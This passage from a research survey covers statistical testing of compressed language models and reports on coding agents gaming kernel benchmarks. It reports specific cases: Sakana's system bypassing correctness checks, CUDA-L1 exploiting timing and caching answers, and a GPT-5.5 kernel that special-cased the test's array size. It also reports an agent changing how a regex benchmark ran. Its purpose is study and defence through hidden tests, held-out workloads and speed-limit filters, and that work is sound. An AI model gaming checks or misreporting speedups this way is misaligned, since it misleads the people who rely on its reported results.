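*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared these measures on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions with a new top token was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence is harder to interpret because, when a change is small, it grows with the square of that change. Felicio estimates that a KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to new top tokens at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions, depending on the model and the text, so KL figures from different reports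 are hard to compare.

Software that computes KL divergence can add its own errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard routine in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, understated the average KL divergence of two nearly lossless models by 19.0% and 4.4%. For many tokens, the routine gave negative values, which are impossible.

The flip rate is the share of questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, relate it to the score:

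new score = old score + v·(2f − 1)/N

When a model is compressed, some of its answers can flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If half the flips are improvements, the score stays the same however many there are. In tests on 69 compressed versions of two models, versions with a higher KL divergence from the original generally scored lower. But among the versions closest to the originals, which buyers would be most likely to choose, KL divergence no longer predicted the score. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence mostly tracks the number of flips and is only weakly related to the fraction that are improvements.

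Flip rates also don't reliably show whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, and only the version with the 9.0% rate had a significant loss of accuracy.

Helcig and colleagues therefore use two standards. A model is "task-lossless" if it keeps at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score. It is "distribution-lossless" if its next-token probabilities overlap with the original's by about 99%, where the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance. They met the first standard with 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight and the second with 5.0 to 6.6. The stricter standard can matter even when accuracy is unchanged, since one task-lossless model generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, which makes it slightly more expensive to run.

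### Testing whether the loss is small enough

Suppose a team gives 1,000 questions to a model and its compressed version, with these results:

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Original wrong** | 37 | 163 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.7%, but 77 answers flipped. If b is the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right, the standard error of the loss is

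√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which is 0.88 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 2.02.

A standard significance test checks for evidence of any loss by treating each flip as a coin toss, equally likely to go either way if compression did no harm. By chance alone, at least 40 of the 77 flips would go from right to wrong 41% of the time, so this result is no evidence of harm. But with few questions, the test will often find no evidence of harm even when the harm is large. With 100 questions, six flips for the worse and four for the better would also be consistent with chance, though the true loss could easily be 7 points.

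A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the loss is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the compressed model passes only if the data rule that out. With a margin of 2 points, the result on the 1,000 questions depends on how strict the test is. The 95% interval reaches 2.02 points, so a team that uses it can't exclude a 2-point loss and must reject the model. Many teams allow a 5% chance of accepting a model whose loss equals the margin, which puts the upper bound at 1.74 points, so the model passes. With a 1-point margin, the model fails either way. The team therefore has to choose both the margin and the error rate in advance.

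The calculation relies on both models answering the same questions. If the team treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would be 1.79 points instead of 0.88. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models.

The required number also depends on the flip rate d and the margin m. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the formula

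n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

With a flip rate of 7.7%, a non-inferiority test with a 5% error rate needs about 1,190 questions for a 2-point margin, or about 4,760 for a 1-point margin, to have an 80% chance of passing a model that has lost no accuracy. A model with a small real loss needs more questions to have the same chance of passing. A harder benchmark can require fewer questions. At typical flip rates, Singh calculates 2,164 for the general-knowledge test MMLU and 749 for GPQA, a harder science test on which fewer answers flip.

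A team can save time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which the result never changed. The remaining questions accounted for most of the flips that compression later caused. To calculate the overall loss, a team still has to divide by the full number of questions.

The margin is a judgment about what users would accept. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) sets it at 3 points, because moving from a 3-billion-weight model to a 7-billion-weight one gained at least 5.2 points. Many developers set no margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance.

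Long answers may have no single correct version, so Kaplan had another model grade them on a seven-point scale and set the margin at 0.3 points. To measure the noise, Kaplan graded two of the original model's answers to each of 220 prompts. Kaplan also used speculative decoding as a control because it shouldn't change quality. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

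An average score can hide a loss on one kind of task. The compressed Llama-3.3-70B, for example, lost 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark. A team that needs every kind of task to stay within the margin has to test each one separately, with enough questions for each.

The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely it is that a bad model will pass by chance, as with ordinary tests, so the team should test the final choice on questions that weren't used in the search.

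### Checking a model from its answers alone

Customers of a model service usually can't see its weights or probabilities, and the provider may compress the model without telling them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that needs only the text of the model's answers. A customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

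The test measures the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. If P is the trusted copy and Q is the service, the distance between them is

E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2·E[k(P, Q)]

where E is an average over pairs of answers, and P′ and Q′ are second answers from the same sources. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Counting each answer as one token, two answers from the trusted copy match 82% of the time, two from the service match 50%, and one from each match 50%. The distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.32. For identical models it would be 0.

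Chance alone produces some distance between small samples. To allow for this, the customer can randomly shuffle all the answers between the two sources, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the service probably isn't running the same model in the same way.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed optimizations that could change the answers, semantic caching at one and quantization at the other.

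Later tests use more information from the trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that ranks an answer from the service against about 100 answers from the trusted copy, using the copy's probabilities. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread.

These tests can show that a model's answers changed, but not whether they got worse. With enough samples, they could flag almost any compressed model, even one that would pass a strict non-inferiority test. They are most useful when the answer probabilities should stay exactly the same, such as when a provider says it serves the original weights or a team adds speculative decoding.

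## Do agents exploit the tests that judge them?

A candidate that passes 2,000 tests on random inputs probably works on most other inputs of that kind, unless someone built it around the tests. Most programming mistakes are unrelated to the tests, so a broad set of tests has a fair chance of catching them. But an agent scored higher for faster code has a reason to find and skip work that the tests never check. If agents do this often, a passed test is weaker evidence for an agent's code than for a person's, which greatly weakens the case for comparative testing.

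Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, where speed is easy to measure and automatic scoring is common. Several of the most impressive early results turned out to be wrong.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translates PyTorch operations into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs, and tries to speed them up over many rounds. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

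Outside analysts failed to confirm the speedups, and Sakana published a correction the same month. The company admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It apologized and promised a revised paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes Nikkei Asia as reporting that the real gain in preliminary results was "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times the original speed.

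The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), tested Sakana's optimizer on 200 tasks from KernelBench. In this benchmark, models try to replace PyTorch code with faster kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after excluding tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different tasks, so their difference doesn't measure exactly how much of the speedup was false.

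Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and used each kernel's measured speedup as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited a weakness in how KernelBench measured time, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. After the researchers fixed the measurement and retrained the model, the mean speedup was 3.12 times and the median was 1.42 times.

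The model found other shortcuts too, such as reducing the size of the problem so the kernel had less to compute. It also stored answers and returned them for later inputs, which occasionally worked because the old answer was within tolerance of the correct one. Training makes such behavior more common because a successful exploit earns a high reward. Li and colleagues therefore capped the reward for unusually fast kernels. They also had a second model inspect any sudden jump in speed, using the three most similar past exploits as examples.

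A large speedup can be legitimate, though. One KernelBench task multiplies an N × N diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary N × M matrix. The standard method takes about N²M multiplications, but scaling each row of the ordinary matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same result with only NM. The CUDA-L1 model found this simplification, and its code ran 64 times as fast as the original.

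### The kernel that returned its input

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on KernelBench. Each model had five independent attempts at each problem and no chance to revise them. KernelBench's standard prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so the models had access to the exact size of each array and the range of its values.

One problem asks for a faster ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

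ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

KernelBench draws the test values for ReLU between 0 and 1, so none of them is negative and the correct output is identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that returns the input without computing anything if the array has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. For any other size, the code runs a real ReLU kernel. This solution passed the standard check and scored a speedup of 374 times.

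Testing it on arrays of other sizes would not expose the shortcut, because the code would then run the real kernel. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the sizes and changed the values. A kernel had to give correct results on four versions of each input:

| Test values | What the version can reveal |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Basic errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors on larger numbers |
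| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors close to zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive numbers |

The version with negative values exposed the faulty ReLU kernel and caught more faulty kernels than any other version. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes unchanged partly because good programmers also write kernels for one fixed size. If a loop always runs 64 times, for example, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and remove the code that controls the loop.

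With the hidden tests and a fairer baseline, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. It still had the best result of the seven models.

### How much of the drop came from exploits

Exploits explain only part of that fall. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision. A one-line setting sends this work to Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. The original benchmark left the setting off, so a kernel that only turned it on could look like a major improvement. Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the PyTorch baseline as well.

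They measured the two corrections separately, with these results for GPT-5.5:

| Type of problem | Original speedup | Drop from fairer baseline | Drop from hidden tests | Final speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 23% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 47% | 3% | 0.85 |

For chains of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, nearly all of the drop came from the baseline. Hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where shortcuts are easier to find. They exposed a faulty kernel from at least one model on 35 of the 250 problems, and 26 of those 35 were single operations.

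A few exploits can noticeably change an average speedup. If 99 kernels run at their original speed and one appears to run 374 times as fast, the geometric mean speedup is 374^(1/100), or about 1.06, while the ordinary mean is 4.73. This is one reason to distrust average speedups that include extreme values.

The final figure of 0.88 may also understate how fast current agents' kernels can be, because these models couldn't measure their code and improve it, as an agent would. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 achieved a genuine speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations.

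### Deliberate special-casing and ordinary mistakes

A kernel can fail a hidden test even when the model that wrote it did not try to cheat. In another of GPT-5.5's kernels, for example, rounding errors became too large when the inputs changed scale. The ReLU kernel, however, detects the test by its size and contains a correct version for everything else, so the model evidently could have submitted the correct version alone.

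More random tests from the same source will eventually find many ordinary mistakes, but they won't find a shortcut that gives the right output for every input the source produces. For example, no number of arrays of positive numbers would reveal the ReLU shortcut.

Many cases are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels. The researchers decided that two of these were legitimate code for a fixed size and four were hacks, but at least two of the four are debatable.

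One of them computes an average over a table with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. It should multiply each column by its own number from a list, but it multiplies each row instead. On random data, the average of more than a billion entries comes out almost the same either way. The code doesn't refer to the test data, so this could be an indexing mistake that the random inputs hid.

The other kernel computes running products, such as 2, 6, 24 for the list 2, 3, 4. It stops when a product reaches exactly zero and leaves the remaining results at zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, so apart from rounding, the results can differ from PyTorch's only if an infinity or an invalid number comes later in the list. But the speedup depends on the test data. Within about 150 steps, products of random numbers between 0 and 1 become too small for the computer to represent, so the kernel can skip nearly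 all of a row with 32,768 entries. On numbers close to 1, it might never stop early.

KernelBench also has three problems whose answer is always zero. One reduces each row to its largest value, then subtracts the average of that single value, which is the value itself. GPT-5.5 identified all three problems and returned zeros, for apparent speedups of up to 235 times. Zhang and colleagues excluded these problems because they don't measure skill at writing kernels. But the solutions preserve behavior perfectly and could be proved equivalent to the original code.

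Some benchmark hacks are harmless to users. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists calling an existing library as reward hacking when the task is to write a new kernel, but someone who only wants the right answer sooner may not mind. Hack rates from benchmarks can therefore overstate how often agents change what a program does.

### NVIDIA's rejected submissions

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent system on 235 kernel problems they extracted from 124 AI models. Their automatic checks and a model judge rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. Shetty and Jain's HackDetector flagged about 30% of attempts to optimize ordinary code, though the two systems used different tasks and definitions.

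Lowered precision was the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 259 submissions (6.4% of the total). In a typical case, the problem calls for 32-bit numbers, but the kernel converts them to 16 bits, does the calculation and converts the result back. A standard 16-bit number holds about three significant digits, compared with about seven for a 32-bit number. The final result is still in the expected 32-bit format, so a check can detect the change only if its tolerance is tight enough.

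Lowering precision isn't always a hack. Lin and colleagues allow it when the result stays within a tight tolerance, and the faster PyTorch setting in KernelBench-Verified also gives up some precision.

Most of the other rejected submissions interfered with the timing or returned stored results. Neither method would make the program faster for a real user with new inputs.

The rejection rate counts only what the checks caught, so the true rate of exploits could be higher. It also doesn't measure how often agents invent new exploits, because one discovery can account for many rejected submissions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent exploits a loophole in one attempt, its later attempts tend to inherit it. If the checks miss an exploit, later attempts may build on it.

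### Speeds that the hardware cannot reach

Some false speedups are detectable without looking at the code, because they exceed what the hardware can do. Lin and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the running time of each problem:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

In the ReLU problem, for example, the array has about 1.61 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading them all and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU in Zhang and colleagues' tests can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least about 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that did all this work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second to run ReLU, one of its simplest operations.

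*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a filter that flags any kernel more than 10% faster than the calculated speed limit, a margin that allows for measurement error. A model then reviews the code for subtler exploits, because a kernel that skips a third of its work may still be slower than the limit.

The filter can also raise false alarms. Lin and colleagues calculate the limit from the arrays' sizes, not their values, so a correct solution that finds a mathematical simplification could beat it. A flagged kernel needs an explanation before anyone concludes that the agent cheated.

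### Why longer searches widen the gap

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares agents' gains on tests they can see with their gains on tests they can't. The researchers ran three models in five agent setups. The agents optimized code against a public set of tasks, and the researchers evaluated the results on a held-out set meant to represent the real goal.

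The score improved on the public tasks but not on the held-out ones in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm problems. The share rose with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but an agent can produce one without cheating. Suppose it tries candidates that are exactly as fast as the original, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the fastest of 10 candidates will appear about 3% faster than the original, and the fastest of 100 about 5%. This apparent gain disappears on a new test. The study's percentages therefore measure how often the public score is misleading, but they can't be used to work out how often an agent deliberately exploited it.

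Human developers have the same problem when they measure every change on one benchmark. The *ICST26 keynote* (2026) explains that the evaluations then stop being independent, and that a tool can improve on that benchmark while staying the same or getting worse on another. Agents run into this problem much sooner because they can try hundreds of changes in a day.

### What held-out tests can restore

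Advocates of testing reply that these failures come from bad tests, which people can fix. The model's ReLU shortcut relied on every value being positive, so one negative number was enough to expose it. After Zhang and colleagues added their hidden tests, the two judges agreed on only six suspicious kernels out of 453.

Some faulty kernels still passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged eight others, whose algebra was wrong but whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. Four fixed changes to the inputs can't cover every fault, and a model with information about those changes could tailor its kernels to them.

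Withholding information from the agent can also help. Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and exact sizes from the prompts for the four kernels they had classified as hacks, then asked for new solutions. None of the new kernels contained the old exploit. This is weak evidence because it covers only four problems, and kernels written without known sizes may be slower. The researchers suggest generally keeping the sizes available but hiding the test values.

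Another defense is to separate the scoring code from the code under test. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, so it can't affect the evaluation of later ones. They repeat the correctness check on random inputs and supply a fresh copy of the data for every timed run, which makes stored answers less useful. A person also reviews any solution that might become the new standard for later submissions.

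Hidden inputs test whether the results are right, but a correct program can still be fast only on the benchmark. A held-out workload, which the agent never uses to tune its code, tests whether the speedup carries over to other uses. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes an experiment with a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent a month improving the engine on a large public benchmark called rebar. Luu had told it not to overfit, which means tuning the code so closely to the benchmark that the gains don't carry over.

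The engine appeared to be 1.4 times as fast as Rust's regex library, one of the fastest available. Luu then tried it on the benchmarks for ripgrep, a text-search tool. It was ten times slower than the Rust library, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. Luu then told the agent that a held-out benchmark would decide how well it had done. After the agent worked on it further, the engine was only 2.4 times slower than the Rust library on the ripgrep benchmarks.

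The public score was also wrong. The agent had changed how the benchmark ran, and after Luu corrected this, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library on rebar instead of 1.4 times faster. Later versions had new problems. For example, one benchmark counts the matches of a pattern that matches any text exactly once, and the engine returned the correct count without reading the text, so the result didn't measure how fast the engine searches.

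Luu's experiment is a single case, and Luu warns that some numbers may be wrong because the analysis was quick. The agent also kept working after it learned about the held-out benchmark, so the improvement may have come partly from the extra time. Still, telling the agent about the benchmark seems to have worked better than telling it not to overfit.

A held-out test loses its value if the agent learns too much from it. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent shown which hidden inputs it failed could add a special case for them without fixing the underlying fault. Even a pass or fail result gives the agent some information each time, so a long search can gradually overfit to the hidden tests.

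The keynote suggests borrowing the reusable holdout from machine learning. In its standard form, a program compares the scores on the public and hidden data. It reports only the public score if the two are close, and otherwise reports the hidden score with random noise added. The developer learns that a gain was false but learns little about the hidden data, so the same data can be used for many more evaluations.

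Asking agents to check themselves has been less reliable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a method in which the agent criticizes its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the score. In some cases this cut the rate of false gains on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce the rate, and in some setups the rate rose.

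A good held-out workload is also useful when nobody suspects an exploit. In a follow-up, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu had an agent add a faster search method to ripgrep. The new method made a few very simple searches two to four times as fast. The gain was about 7% on held-out searches that resembled Luu's normal use and were long enough to benefit.

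## How strict must acceptance checks be, and what does strictness cost?

Hidden inputs make it harder to tailor a kernel to its test, but someone still has to choose the inputs and decide how closely the results must match. A stricter check produces fewer false accepts but more false rejects. People also disagree about which differences count as failures, so one careful check can accept a kernel that another rejects. Researchers have measured these errors most thoroughly for GPU kernels.

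### The usual check

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, compare a new kernel with the PyTorch original on five random inputs, all with the same array sizes and number format. Most later benchmarks do something similar. In KernelBench's original setting, each output y passes if

|y − y_ref| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01·|y_ref|

This check is quick, but it can miss large errors when the correct outputs are small. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With 100,000 random scores, the average probability is 0.00001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. According to Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the AI evaluation organization METR removed 43 KernelBench tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark, some because their outputs were no larger than the tolerance. The lab has since repaired many tasks and added more varied random inputs.

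An exact comparison is too strict because rounding can make even the reference fail to match its own output. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) explains that the library doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or between CPUs and GPUs. Even running an operation on part of an array can give slightly different values from running it on the whole array and taking the same part.

Fixing the order of operations, as Thinking Machines Lab did, can also make computation much slower. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a measurement of FlashAttention-3, a kernel used in language models, in which making the training step deterministic reduced throughput by up to 37.9%.

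### How much rounding error to allow

A better tolerance grows with the square root of the number of terms, like the one that Budanaz and colleagues use for numerical routines. To derive it, suppose a kernel adds N numbers one at a time. Let ε again be the rounding unit, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers). Each addition rounds the running total sₖ and introduces an error sₖδₖ, where |δₖ| is at most ε/2. If we ignore the tiny products of these errors, the error in the final sum is

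E ≈ Σ sₖδₖ

Suppose no running total is larger than S. In the worst case, every rounding error has the same sign, and E reaches N·(ε/2)·S. But if the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so the standard deviation of E is at most √N·(ε/2)·S. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, use a tolerance of about

4·ε·√N·scale

where the scale reflects the size of the numbers involved. If it equals S, the tolerance is eight times the limit on the standard deviation, so a correct kernel should pass easily.

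For 1,048,576 terms, √N is 1,024 and the tolerance is about 0.0005 × scale. At a scale of 1, this is about a twentieth of KernelBench's fixed allowance of 0.01.

The √N rule can fail. Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, calls it only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding, because the errors aren't truly random. For example, if a kernel adds 4,096 ones in a standard 16-bit format, the total stops at 2,048, half the correct answer. The format has only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Good kernels avoid this by keeping the running total in 32 bits, even if the inputs have 16.

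Many parallel kernels are also more accurate than the rule predicts. They add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for 1,048,576 terms. With this method, the worst-case error grows with log₂ N instead of N, as *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) notes.

### Seeded bugs

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a stricter check on 24 small kernels. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar planted a bug in each of the other nine to imitate mistakes that language models make, such as omitting a square root. The check varied the array sizes, used both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and compared each result with a 64-bit calculation. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added another correct and faulty pair and ran the test on five types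 of GPU. On every type, the check again caught all the faulty kernels and passed all the correct ones.

One of the bugs shows why array size matters. A softmax kernel divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. It reads the scores in blocks and fills any empty slots in the last block. The correct filler is −∞, because exp(−∞) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel uses 0, so each empty slot adds exp(0) = 1. If three scores of 0 occupy a block of four, each should get a probability of 1/3, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4.

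With 256 scores the block has no empty slots, so the faulty kernel's output is correct. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes and none of 10 tests with regular sizes. It would pass a check that used only 256 scores, however tight the tolerance.

Sarkar reports that a check using one array size passed all nine faulty kernels. But KernelBench's tolerance should catch some of them. For example, one kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 in the GELU function, so it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1.

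Sarkar built the collection, so we know which kernels are faulty and can count both false accepts and false rejects. But the results don't measure how often models introduce these faults, and they are weak evidence that the check rarely rejects correct code. Even if the 15 correct kernels were a random sample of real ones, a check that rejects 18% of correct kernels would have a 5% chance of passing all 15.

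### The price of a tighter tolerance

A companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), measured the drawbacks of tighter tolerances. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each test that the correct kernel passed, then set the new tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. The old, hand-picked tolerances were up to 2,184 times looser.

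| | Hand-picked tolerance | Measured tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of faulty kernels that found an error | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
| Tests of correct kernels that raised a false alarm | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

The first row can't reach 100%, because some faulty kernels give correct results on some inputs. The second row may understate the false alarms, because the tolerance was set and tested on the same runs.

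Whether the tighter tolerance is worthwhile depends on what share of candidates are faulty. Suppose a team runs 10,000 tests, half of them on faulty kernels. At Sarkar's rates, the tighter tolerance finds about 460 more errors and raises about 50 false alarms. If only 1% of the tests are on faulty kernels, it finds about nine more errors and raises about 105 false alarms.

Frequent false alarms also lead developers to weaken a check. The PyTorch code change *Raise XPU tolerances for bf16 ResNet & BotNet TorchBench* loosened the limits after several models failed accuracy tests. In one model, small rounding errors from successive normalization steps added up to more than the limit.

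### Twelve gates for 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha looked for faults in kernels that a model had written. Their checker has twelve tests, or gates, based on Veit's list of ways kernels fail. They first ran it on nineteen deliberately broken kernels, and it rejected all of them. It passed seven of their own kernels that they had verified separately, though they had used six of those to set its tolerances.

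They then took kernels from a public dataset for training kernel-writing models. The dataset doesn't record whether a kernel was correct, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as evidence that the original system had accepted it. After they excluded kernels that their tests couldn't handle or that failed because of compiler problems, 2,638 remained. Ten of the twelve gates applied to this kind of kernel, including these:

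| Requirement | Failure rate where it applied |
|---|---|
| Invalid or infinite values appear in the same places as in the reference's output | 34.2% |
| Correct results on varied inputs, including very large and very small numbers | 23.6% |
| Correct results for other array sizes | 18.1% |
| A 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 13.8% |
| Identical results in five repeated runs | 4.9% |

Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one of the stricter checker's gates. KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 kernels, but 1,487 of those failed the stricter checker. Only 14 kernels passed the stricter checker and failed KernelBench's.

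A tighter tolerance alone would produce a one-sided result like this, since any kernel that passes the tighter version of a check also passes the looser one. Shah and Shrestha take the imbalance as a sign that the usual check also has a blind spot. Their stronger evidence is the 1,263 kernels that still passed KernelBench's check and failed theirs after they tightened KernelBench's tolerance to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

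They also examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken, eight to depend on the choice of tolerance, and seven to be outside the scope of the test. One of the broken kernels returned an invalid result for an ordinary input of one million. Another, with a recorded speedup of 4.04 times, stored every result in the same memory, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

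To avoid arguments about tolerances, Shah and Shrestha emphasize the narrower figure of 1,043 kernels (39.5%) that failed a test with no tolerance, such as whether two runs give identical results. But 868 of these failed the gate for invalid and infinite values. Without that gate, 229 kernels (8.7%) fail.

### Is the handling of NaN and infinity part of the contract?

A computer returns NaN ("not a number") for an undefined calculation such as 0/0, and infinity when a result is too large for the number format. Shah and Shrestha put both into the inputs and require the kernel's output to have them in the same places as PyTorch's. A kernel can easily fail this check. For example, some GPU instructions for max(x, 0) return 0 when x is NaN, while PyTorch's ReLU function returns NaN.

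Shah and Shrestha argue that the reference defines correct behavior, because each kernel is supposed to replace a specific PyTorch module without any other change. NaN also alerts developers to errors, and it revealed two in Shah and Shrestha's own code by spreading to the output. If a kernel had replaced the NaNs with ordinary numbers, training could have continued on corrupted data.

However, nobody told the models that wrote these kernels how to handle NaN, and Shah and Shrestha concede that the kernels may never have been meant to support such inputs. Veit's example contract for an attention kernel requires finite inputs. Established libraries also differ in how they handle NaN. Veit cites tests in which a standard PyTorch operation on AMD hardware replaced NaN with values interpolated from nearby data.

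PyTorch's linear algebra functions have no guaranteed behavior when an input contains NaN or infinity, and may return such values, report an error or crash. This exception doesn't cover the sums and softmaxes that make up much of the audited set, so it only partly excuses the kernels that failed.

Shah and Shrestha made an exception of their own. They left the handling of subnormals, which are numbers extremely close to zero, out of the 39.5% because many production kernels deliberately round them to zero. Someone could similarly call a kernel's treatment of NaN a convention. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on what the contract includes:

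| Requirements without a tolerance | Kernels that fail |
|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha's narrower set, plus subnormals | 43.7% |
| Shah and Shrestha's narrower set | 39.5% |
| The same set without NaN and infinity | 8.7% |
| Also without identical results in repeated runs | 3.9% |

The last row covers kernels that reused memory, caused a GPU error or didn't run at all, and few people would defend those kernels. The 39.5% is better understood as the share that differed from the reference in some exact way.

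Veit suggests that every kernel should declare whether it passes NaN through, masks it or reports an error. For an optimization, it makes sense to keep the reference's NaN behavior unless the user waives it, because the user is more likely than the agent to know whether NaN can reach the kernel.

### KernelAudit

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, evaluated the checks themselves. They judge each kernel on three dimensions:

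- **Semantic correctness:** the outputs match the reference on valid inputs.
- **Implementation integrity:** the kernel does the main computation itself if the task requires this, and doesn't call a library to do it.
- **Measurement integrity:** the reported time covers all the work.

A kernel passes only if it meets all three requirements, and it fails if it is proven to violate any one of them. If the evidence is insufficient, the verdict is "unresolved". This happens, for example, when the reference itself returns NaN or infinity, or when its 32-bit and 64-bit versions differ too much to set a sensible tolerance. Shah and Shrestha would still compare the two outputs when the reference returns NaN or infinity.

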